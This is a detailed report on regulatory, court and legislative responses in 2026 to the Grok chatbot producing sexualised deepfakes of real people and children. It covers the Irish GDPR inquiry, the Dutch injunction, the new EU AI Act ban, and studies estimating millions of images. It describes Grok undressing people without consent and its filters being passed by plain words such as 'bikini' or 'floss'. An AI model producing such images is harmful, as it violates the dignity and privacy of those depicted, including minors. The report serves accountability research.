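"Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest", the news item that Ofcom (2026) published that day, covers two separate matters. X had just sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users report. The report follows from promises X made on 15 May, which Ofcom described as separate from the Grok case, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*. The quarterly report is therefore not evidence of progress on Grok's images.

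If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the Act, it will issue a provisional notice with its evidence. X can then respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom planned to publish another update before the end of 2026.

### Ireland's inquiry into X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) notified XIUC of its inquiry on 16 February and announced it the next day, after several weeks of contact with the company. The inquiry concerns the apparent creation and publication on X of intimate or sexualised images of people in the EEA, including children, with Grok. The DPC, acting under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, named four articles of the GDPR:

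- Article 5 contains the general principles, such as fairness, transparency and accuracy.
- Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data.
- Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product's design and default settings.
- Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to create a high risk for people.

The Article 35 question may be the easiest to decide, because it depends largely on documents. In Canada, the OPC could treat the gaps in X Corp.'s assessment only as evidence of carelessness, but under the GDPR a missing assessment can itself be a violation. XIUC may have written a better assessment for Europe.

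The maximum fine depends on which articles X is found to have broken. Several reports on the case, such as European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*, give the maximum as 4% of worldwide turnover, which applies to Articles 5 and 6. The maximum for Articles 25 and 35 is €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is greater. If the DPC found only that X had designed the tool badly and skipped the assessment, the lower maximum would apply.

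*Collateral Damage*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the DPC's inquiry as one into whether xAI processed data lawfully, but the DPC's announcement names only XIUC. The difference matters because the two companies have divided responsibility for personal data between them. XIUC's privacy policy names XIUC as the "controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) for people who use X in the Netherlands. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) notes that xAI's European policy names xAI as the controller of data on people in the Netherlands. An inquiry into XIUC alone may therefore not cover pictures that people make on Grok's own website.

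It is slightly unclear which parts of X the inquiry covers. Malta's regulator republished the Irish announcement on the same day, and its copy, IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), refers to images made "via the @Grok account". The text on the DPC's own website does not include those words. If the DPC deleted them after publication, it may have wanted the inquiry to cover the private chat window in X too.

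### How a cross-border GDPR case runs

As X's lead authority, the DPC runs the case. The other national authorities can't simply open their own GDPR cases against XIUC over the same images, but they can influence the outcome. Articles 60 and 65 of the GDPR set out how:

1. The lead authority investigates and hears the company. The GDPR sets no deadline for this stage.
2. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which for a platform as large as X means practically all of them.
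3. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft overlooks a violation.
4. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
5. If it rejects the objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. The Board has one month to reach a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the matter is complex. If it still can't agree, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority.
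6. The lead authority then has one month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

Privacy International quotes measures on deepfakes from December 2025 in which Italy's regulator, the Garante, required both a legal basis under Article 6 and one of the conditions in Article 9(2). Article 9 protects especially sensitive data, including data about a person's sex life, and the most obvious of its conditions is explicit consent. The DPC did not name Article 9 in its announcement, although its list was not exhaustive. If the DPC's draft ignored Article 9, the Garante could object that it had missed the most serious violation.

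Lawyers could argue either way about whether an invented naked body is data about anyone's sex life, and such a dispute can end up before the Board.

If the DPC circulated a draft on 1 March 2027, the other regulators would have until 29 March to object. If the DPC rejected an objection and referred the dispute to the Board on 30 April, the Board could take until the middle of July, and the DPC until the middle of August. A single contested point could therefore add nearly five months to the case after the DPC had finished its investigation.

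The DPC's first contested case under these rules involved the same company, then called Twitter. The DPC opened it in January 2019, circulated a draft in May 2020 and announced a fine of €450,000 in December 2020, after the Board told it to increase the amount it had proposed. The case took 23 months, although it was only about whether Twitter had reported and documented a data breach properly. At the same pace, the Grok inquiry would end in January 2028, but it could easily take longer because the DPC calls it "large-scale".

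The process is slow for understandable reasons. A company facing a fine of 4% of its turnover will probably go to court, so the DPC has to document every step. The objections also stop a single country from being lenient with companies that employ many of its residents. But a decision in 2028 doesn't help someone whose picture is circulating now. In urgent cases, Article 66 allows another authority to impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority.

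On 26 January, the European Commission opened a separate investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU. The Commission investigates very large platforms itself, so it does not have to go through the GDPR's system of drafts and objections. When it opened the case, it said the risks "appear to have materialised", which is much more pointed than anything in the ICO's or the DPC's announcement.

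### Other Irish cases involving X

Two later Irish actions were not progress on Grok's images. On 8 September, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its first formal investigation under the country's Online Safety Code to examine whether X's age checks work (Molloy, 2026, *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*).

In November the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which cites *Politico*. These people are in a similar position to deepfake victims, since a company used their data because of something another person did. But the request was about training data, so we can't infer anything from it about the February inquiry.

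X's agreement to pause training shows that the DPC can sometimes get a result without a formal decision. X may have found this request easy to accept because customers would hardly notice a pause in training, unlike the loss of Grok's picture editing.

### The Dutch court order

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly and went to court. On 4 February it demanded that X and xAI stop producing the images. After receiving no answer, it applied on 19 February for summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge can issue a provisional order without a full trial. The judge ruled on 26 March.

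Offlimits formally served its summons on 24 February, one day after the Joint Statement. The foundation had already sent the companies a draft five days before serving it, so the summons does not appear to have been a response to the regulators.

Both sides told the court that they wanted to prevent non-consensual fake nudes and child sexual abuse material, but they disagreed about whether the companies were doing enough. The companies said they had strengthened their safeguards on 4 and 20 January and "categorically" denied that Grok still allowed such images.

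The judge found problems in the companies' account. The companies claimed that Grok could not produce child abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They said the January measures applied to Grok's chat window in X and to its website, but apparently did not mention the standalone app.

Offlimits also had evidence that the safeguards could fail. On 9 March it used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video showing him undressed, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. According to the judgment's chronology, the companies had sent their categorical denial three days earlier, although the judge later says both happened on the same day.

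One video shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. It was enough in this case because the judge expected the companies to demonstrate that their measures worked, and they had not. They also had difficulty demonstrating this in Canada.

The companies had one fair complaint, that Offlimits gave them little time to respond to its evidence. At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits told their lawyers that it could still produce illegal images but did not explain how. The lawyers asked which account and instructions it had used, and when, so that the companies could investigate. Offlimits sent examples two days later, the day before the hearing. A researcher who finds a security flaw would normally give the company more time to fix it. But the companies had ignored Offlimits' letter for a month and proposed a meeting only after it had sued them, so the judge was not persuaded that they had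 been eager to talk.

### What the Dutch order requires

The court banned the companies from generating or distributing sexual images in which Grok partly or fully undresses people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also banned them from making, offering or distributing child sexual abuse material in the country. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks either ban. The companies must also tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

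The Dutch court, like the OPC, concluded that X and xAI must prevent unlawful results even though users write the instructions. The court could also order them to do so, which the OPC could not.

The GDPR could not support the whole ruling because, as the court pointed out, a picture of a child who does not exist may involve nobody's personal data. Offlimits therefore based the second part of its claim on tort law, the general law on wrongful harm. Data protection authorities face the same limit. They can act on a fake nude of a real schoolgirl, but an image of an invented child is generally a matter for the police, the criminal courts or a regulator like Ofcom.

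Each company that disobeys the Dutch court's order owes €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). X Corp., XIUC and xAI were all defendants, so the total could reach €30 million. Each would reach its limit after 100 days of disobeying and would then owe nothing more unless Offlimits went back to court. The threat to remove Grok from X is probably the stronger incentive to comply.

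Robbert Hoving, the managing director of Offlimits, said that the ruling "applies worldwide" because Grok does not take the victim's location into account. This overstates the ruling's legal scope, since the first ban protects only people who live in the Netherlands and the second covers only what happens there. He has a point in practice, though, because Grok cannot determine where the person in a photograph lives. Blocking Dutch users would not protect a woman from Utrecht if a user in Brazil uploaded her photograph, so the simplest way to comply is to stop Grok from undressing real people anywhere.

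The order is provisional, and Offlimits did not ask for damages. No appeal ruling or penalty payment appears to be public, so it is unclear how much the order has changed Grok. Jahangir calls the order the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent. Offlimits obtained it before any of the regulators had finished an investigation.

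### Italy, France and the governments that blocked Grok

Italy's regulator warned in January 2026 that making such images with Grok could seriously violate the GDPR and might also be a crime, particularly if the images show minors. A regulator can issue a warning quickly and without making a finding against a company.

The Garante had gone further in October 2025 against Clothoff, a dedicated nudification service. It ordered the British Virgin Islands company behind the service to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Italy could act alone because the company had no base in the EU, so no other authority had the lead. National authorities might be able to act directly against xAI for the same reason, provided that it has no main base in the EU either. Enforcing an order against an offshore company is harder than issuing one, as the Clearview AI affair showed.

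France's privacy regulator signed the Joint Statement, but the best-known French action is a criminal investigation. French authorities had raided X's Paris offices by mid-February. The suspected offences include complicity in the possession of child pornography, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe*. The raid, like the ICO's decision to open a case, does not prove an offence.

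Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January without waiting for a legal finding. Privacy International also names Britain, France, India, Japan and the Philippines among the countries that opened investigations, demanded the removal of content or temporarily blocked the service, but it doesn't say which country did what. A block stops new images faster than any other measure, at least from users who don't know how to get around it. But it also cuts off everyone who uses Grok for something harmless, and it can't remove pictures that people have already saved.

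### A ruling in the United States

No American body signed the Joint Statement, but xAI is also in court in the United States, where it is challenging Minnesota's ban on fake nude images made with AI as unconstitutional. Minnesota was the first American state to pass such a ban. In early September 2026 a federal judge left it in force while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether the ban is constitutional. If the ban survives, xAI will face a binding rule in its own country, which a court there can enforce without help from abroad.

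## New bans on nudification tools and who enforces them

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. A regulator can now act against such a tool because of what it does, without first working out whose personal data the company used and on what legal basis. But few of the privacy regulators that signed the Joint Statement will enforce the ban, because most EU countries have given the job to other bodies or have not yet assigned it.

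The ban is part of the 2024 AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Lawmakers added it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package meant mainly to simplify the Act. On 4 February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among a growing group of countries that wanted a ban because of Grok, but warned that legal constraints might keep new prohibitions out of the package. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the EU institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May, and the European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57.

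The Joint Statement came out 19 days after Bertuzzi's report, so it did not start this process. It may have helped the ban's supporters. However, the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) mention a 20 January opinion by two of the signatories, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, but not the statement itself.

### What the two prohibitions cover

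The first prohibition bars AI systems from producing realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent must be for making that particular material, so a woman who posted a beach photograph has not agreed to a nude version of it, and a model who agreed to one nude picture has not agreed to a different one.

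The European Union's ban applies even when the body shown is computer-generated. It requires only a credible depiction of the person's face, voice or body, which need not match how the person really looks or sounds. This avoids a weak point in the Canadian findings on Grok, which treated an invented body as if it disclosed something about the real one.

The second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It includes wholly synthetic material, so it can apply to images of a child who does not exist. The Amsterdam court pointed out that the GDPR may not protect such a child. There is an exception for work that national law allows, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. Without that exception, a tester who tried to get past a filter could be breaking the law.

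Both bans apply to companies that offer a system and to "deployers" who use one for the forbidden purpose. Someone who gets such an image by accident does not break them. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may well escape the ban, though criminal law can still apply. Stanciuc writes that anyone who uses an app for this purpose is covered, which is probably too broad.

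### When a general image generator breaks the ban

A dedicated nudification site breaks the ban because it is intended to make sexual images of people without their consent. An app for adults who want sexual pictures of themselves can remain legal, but it needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent. Checking each photograph against a live selfie is more realistic for such an app than for a general chatbot.

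General image generators, which nobody designed for this purpose, break the ban only if all of the following are true:

- The forbidden images are a reasonably foreseeable result of how the system works, and users can get them repeatedly.
- Users can get them without significant technical changes to the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that the company notices or hears about.

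The European Union gives examples of safeguards in recital 12. A company can remove unsuitable material from its training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, restrict how people use the tool, look for signs of abuse and act on reports. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, which would now include asking for "floss".

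The EU regulation is more lenient than the Canadian finding on consent, which, taken literally, allows no failures. A company with a very good filter could probably defend itself in the EU if it fixed any flaws after learning of them. But the regulation does not define an acceptable failure rate, so companies and regulators may disagree about the same test results.

Grok as it worked in early January 2026 would probably have failed all three tests. xAI's own risk assessment had mentioned sexual exploitation, users repeatedly obtained the images, and simple wording was enough to get past the filters. The ban does not apply to what happened then. Whether Grok complies today depends on its current safeguards.

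The ban can also apply to developers who publish systems for others to download. The OPC's reasoning probably does not cover them. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases and calls for corrective measures that are reasonable for them. If somebody retrains a downloaded model on pornography and uses it to run a website, the original developer can argue that this took significant technical modification. The person who runs the website then has to comply instead.

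Shultz and colleagues want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and "gateway" sites, which put links to nudification tools next to a named person's biography or portrait. A site that only links to a tool does not offer an AI system itself, so it is probably outside the ban.

### Bikinis, cartoons and face swaps

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The draft complements its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which it describes as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recital 12 of the regulation already deals with many hard cases. The table applies it to some examples, assuming the person shown is an adult and, unless stated otherwise, has not consented.

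| What the AI system makes | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A photograph of a colleague, changed to show her in an ordinary bikini | No, because her intimate parts stay covered |
| A realistic nude of a politician standing on the moon | Yes, because only the person has to look real |
| A cartoon of the same politician naked | No |
| A realistic nude of someone who does not exist | No |
| An existing nude with a new background or better lighting | No |
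| An existing topless photograph, changed to full nudity | Yes |
| A picture of a customer in a dress, in a virtual fitting room | No |
| A simulation of a patient's breasts before surgery | No, if she has explicitly consented |

Most importantly, a tool does not break the ban by producing a picture of a woman in a bikini, although a stranger who makes one and posts it under her holiday photographs may humiliate her. The OPC's findings covered the wider category of "sexualised" deepfakes. Privacy law is therefore still needed in the EU, even for pictures that are plainly sexual in intent.

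Face swaps are harder to classify. If a tool puts a colleague's face on the actress in an existing pornographic video, the better reading is that it has generated a new video of the colleague. A lawyer could argue that the swap is exempt, because the regulation exempts changes that neither expose more of any intimate parts shown nor alter the sexual activity. But the examples in the recital are innocuous edits, such as adding a heading, and exempting face swaps would legalise one of the oldest kinds of deepfake.

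The ban also leaves out non-sexual deepfakes, such as a fake video of a doctor recommending diet pills. A different rule applies to them. Since 2 December, companies whose image generators were on the EU market before August have had to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A mark may help a platform recognise the doctor's video as fake, but it does not let her prevent anyone from making it.

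### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that made the model, with a few exceptions. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok on X belongs to the second group. Grok's own website and app probably belong to the first, since xAI makes both the model and the product.

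A single regulator, the AI Office, can therefore examine all three versions of Grok, which Ofcom could not do and the DPC may not be doing. It can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises, make the company's promises binding and order it to comply. If the company ignores an order, the AI Office can add penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

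The Commission has been investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act since January. Recital 32 lets it use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. X has little reason to agree, so the AI Office may have to ask for some of the same documents again.

National market surveillance authorities deal with the remaining systems. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, calls them the primary enforcers of the ban, which is true for a nudification site that runs on another company's model but not for Grok. They can see a provider's documents, data sets and source code, require changes and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them, including people who do not appear in the images.

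A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to look into it. The Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. That is quick compared with a cross-border GDPR case, but the deadline covers only the decision on whether to act.

### Where privacy regulators have the role

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and many missed the deadline. According to a list kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, nine states had clearly appointed their authorities by 17 June 2026, twelve had done so in part or had published plans, and six had appointed none.

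| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Data protection authority appointed, alongside others | Denmark, Malta |
| Data protection authority proposed | Luxembourg, Netherlands, Slovakia |
| No authority appointed | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |
| Other bodies appointed or proposed | The remaining 16 |

Of the five states in the first two rows, only Malta and the Netherlands have a national privacy regulator that signed the Joint Statement. The regulators of Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia also signed, but their countries had no authority at all for the AI Act. Italy's privacy regulator has been among the most active against nudification tools, but Italy gave the AI Act role to its cybersecurity agency.

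The count may be slightly too low, because Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies, which the institute does not name, and the DPC could be one of them. The list also doesn't show which authority handles prohibited systems when several share the work. Malta's privacy regulator, for example, may never get a nudification case.

Some entries may also be out of date or disputed. Germany's law was still before parliament in June, but the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator, now describes its tasks as the national contact point in *Single Point of Contact*. The institute lists three Danish authorities under a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper article from 6 August, reports that Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor. The newspaper may have been referring to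 the rules that began to apply that month, which the earlier law may not have covered.

Privacy regulators without a formal role keep their GDPR powers, and the AI Act gives some of them a new source of evidence. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. All 27 countries have named such bodies, and Hungary named only its data protection authority. If a market surveillance authority has obtained a nudification company's test results, a privacy regulator with this right could use them in its own case.

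### Maximum fines for large and small companies

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. News reports such as Stanciuc's mention only the rule for large companies, but many nudification sites may be small enough for the lower limit to apply.

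EU law generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The next size up is a "small mid-cap". In 2026 lawmakers gave small mid-caps the gentler calculation for some other violations of the AI Act, but not for violations of this ban. Jarovsky also reads the rules this way.

| Hypothetical company | Yearly turnover | 7% of turnover | Which limit applies | Maximum fine |
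|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification site with 10 staff | €2 million | €140,000 | Lower | €140,000 |
| App maker with 240 staff | €50 million | €3.5 million | Lower | €3.5 million |
| Small mid-cap with 400 staff | €100 million | €7 million | Higher | €35 million |
| Large technology company | €10 billion | €700 million | Higher | €700 million |

A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million thus risks a fine of about 26 days' revenue. An owner who doubts that regulators will ever find him may treat that as a business expense. The more lenient rule makes sense for a start-up whose filter was not quite good enough, but there seems to be little reason for it to protect a company whose whole product is illegal. An order to withdraw the tool from the EU would cost such a company far more than the fine.

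The Act applies to providers outside the EU if they offer their systems in the EU, as the marked-up text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. But an authority may struggle to collect €140,000 from an anonymous offshore company, just as European regulators struggled to collect their fines from Clearview AI.

### The Commission's requests to app stores and search engines

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission formally requested information from Google about its Play store and search engine, from Apple about its App Store, and from Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked whether the services had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

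The requests rely on the Digital Services Act. They are not accusations of lawbreaking, and the Commission would have to take further steps before it could fine the four services. The requests are a sensible place to start because app stores are often the main way people get these apps. Apple can remove an app for all its EU users at once. Unlike an offshore developer, it also has an address and a business to protect.

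Removing apps from stores doesn't affect websites. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. Search engines could make those sites harder to find. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. They also want payment companies, hosting companies and domain registrars to check whom they serve. A site that can't take card payments would lose many of its customers, even if nobody identified its owner.

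### National offences and removal deadlines

National criminal law, not the AI Act, decides whether making a fake nude is a crime. Prosecutors can use criminal law alongside the Act's ban, provided that nobody receives two criminal punishments for the same conduct.

A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to produce a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without their consent and then make it public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't cover people who make such images but keep them private, although countries can set stricter rules. France made publishing sexual deepfakes a specific crime in 2024. Italy's 2025 AI law punishes people who harm someone by spreading a deceptive deepfake, sexual or not.

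In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Making one, or asking someone else to make it, became a crime in February 2026, shortly before the Joint Statement. In December 2025, ministers announced an offence of creating or supplying nudification tools. They planned to create it through the Crime and Policing Bill, and later chose the same bill for a rule requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues described the 48-hour rule as enacted by October 2026, so the offence on tools has probably become law too, though it may not have taken effect yet.

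Parliament wrote Canada's criminal offence of sharing intimate images for recordings of real people, and it does not clearly cover deepfakes. In December 2025 the government proposed extending it to them. British Columbia, whose privacy regulator also signed the Joint Statement, already lets victims ask a tribunal to order the removal of an intimate image, including an altered one. South Korea has one of the strictest laws among the signatories' countries. Since 2024 it has punished people who make sexual deepfakes, even if they never meant to share them, and people who knowingly possess or watch them.

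The United States, which has no signatory to the joint statement, also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request. Shultz and colleagues point out that the regulation that introduced the new ban did not add a fixed deadline for the EU. A victim in Paris may therefore wait longer than one in Manchester for the same platform to remove the same kind of picture.

### Banning the tool, punishing the user or removing the image

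Suppose a boy in Antwerp finds a nudification site through a search engine, uploads a photo of a 15-year-old classmate and sends the result to his friends. An offshore company owns the site and runs it on a model it downloaded.

The site breaks both of the EU's new prohibitions. Because its owner did not make the model, the case belongs to a national authority, and Belgium had not appointed one as of June. The girl can still complain to the Belgian privacy regulator under the GDPR, or go to court. In the next few weeks, neither is likely to have much effect on an anonymous company abroad.

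The main objection to banning nudification tools is that a ban works best against companies that are easy to find, and the worst sites are hard to find. A ban could also discourage legitimate products, so lawmakers limited it to realistic images of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity and required only reasonable safeguards from general tools. Making easy tools scarce should still prevent many nudified images, because most teenagers want a quick result and won't set up an image model on their own computer.

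The police can identify the boy much more easily than the site's owner. Punishing him holds the person who chose to hurt her responsible, and the threat of punishment may deter other pupils. But the site will keep serving other customers, and the police have to investigate each one separately. Many offenders are children, for whom a criminal record may be too harsh. A school or youth court may deal with him better than an ordinary prosecution would.

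Removing the picture helps the girl most directly, especially if it happens within 48 hours, but she has to know about it first, and no platform can delete the copies on her classmates' phones. Michael McNamara, an MEP who co-led the European Parliament's work on the package, made this argument for the ban. According to Kitson, he said victims had been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and "now we are stopping it at source".

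AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies how automated systems affect society, supported the ban in April, similarly arguing that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how the images spread. It also wanted AI tools to ask for consent whenever they depict real people, but lawmakers require a way to collect consent only in systems intended for intimate images and rely on filters for other systems.

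## Measurements of the images and tests of the tools

Grok posted between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised images on X in the days around New Year 2026, according to the two most detailed outside estimates. By mid-January, almost six weeks before the Joint Statement, such images had become much rarer on its public account, but reporters could still get them from Grok in private. Most of the biggest nudification sites were still online when the EU's ban took effect in December.

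### How many images @Grok posted

The main estimates cover only the public @Grok account. Grok's full output was therefore larger, but it is unclear by how much.

The highest estimate, about 3 million sexualised images, comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that @Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, they classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, and applied that share to all 4.6 million.

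Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times, estimated that @Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X between 31 December and 8 January. According to data from a company that collects posts on X, @Grok posted 4.4 million images in that period, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, a week after xAI added the "Edit Image" button.

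The figure of over 6,000 images an hour comes from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed @Grok's posts for 24 hours in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour. That was almost 100 times as many as on five other platforms combined, according to heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*.

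In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that @Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, but did not estimate a total. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Total | Per hour |
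|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | Not given | 161,000 | 6,700 |

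### Why the estimates differ

The two large estimates give similar totals for the images @Grok posted, so they differ mainly in which of those images they count. The New York Times counted only images of women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of anyone. The Center's definition also included swimwear, so a realistic picture of a man in swimming trunks would count toward its total.

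In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed this way. This is close to the 41% in The New York Times, although the two samples cover mostly different days.

With a random sample of 20,000, chance could move the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction. Mistakes by the AI tool matter more. The tool had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million. If they were all missed images, it would be about 3.3 million.

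Bouchaud made claims only about the images collected for the AI Forensics sample and did not describe the sample as random. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply its 53% by the 4.6 million images from the other study, especially since the two studies cover different periods.

### Real people and consent

None of these counts shows how many real people Grok undressed without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at the requests or the original photographs, so its count of 3 million images may include images of invented people, images that users requested of themselves, and edits of photographs that were already sexual. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada goes further than the evidence when it calls them 3 million "sexualized deepfakes".

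Other evidence suggests that many of the people depicted had not agreed to the images. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Most were replies, 97.5% of them to somebody else's post. That figure includes people who only wanted a question answered, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. Recognisable public figures appeared in 6% of the pictures, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

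In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) analysed 1,625 abusive requests to Grok from 7 January and found that 72% were about women. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexualised, compared with 66% of those about men. Other requests about men sought to humiliate them, for example by dressing them as a "terrorist". Counts of bikinis don't capture this kind of harm, which the Joint Statement covers as "other harmful content". CIR looked only at abusive requests, so its figures don't show how common abuse was.

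AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from later in January, also reports that simple, direct requests were enough to get the pictures. This contradicts X and xAI, which told the OPC that users had got past the safeguards with innocent-looking words. Bouchaud's earlier finding that "bikini", "remove" and "clothing" were among the common words in the requests supports the brief. Some users may still have needed tricks to get more explicit pictures, but the companies can't blame such tricks for pictures produced by a plain request for a bikini.

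### Images of children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.5% of all the images and 0.8% of the sexualised ones. Extrapolating to the full 11 days gives about 23,000 images, or 88 an hour. Because this estimate rests on only 101 images, chance affects it more, and the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The researchers used AI to find these images and then checked by hand that the person in each was clearly under 18.

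AI Forensics' figure of 2% is four times as high, but it covers everyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, including fully clothed children and people just old enough to be adults. Bouchaud examined this group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition of a sexualised image and covered the busiest days, which may explain its higher figure. Both studies relied on ages guessed from pictures.

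According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people with the image's direct URL could still open it.

### How far the images fell in January

AI Forensics checked @Grok's images again on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10% showed people in minimal attire, down from 53%. The OPC gives the figure as "close to 10%". AI Forensics did not say how many images it checked the second time, but a fall this large is unlikely to be chance unless the sample was tiny.

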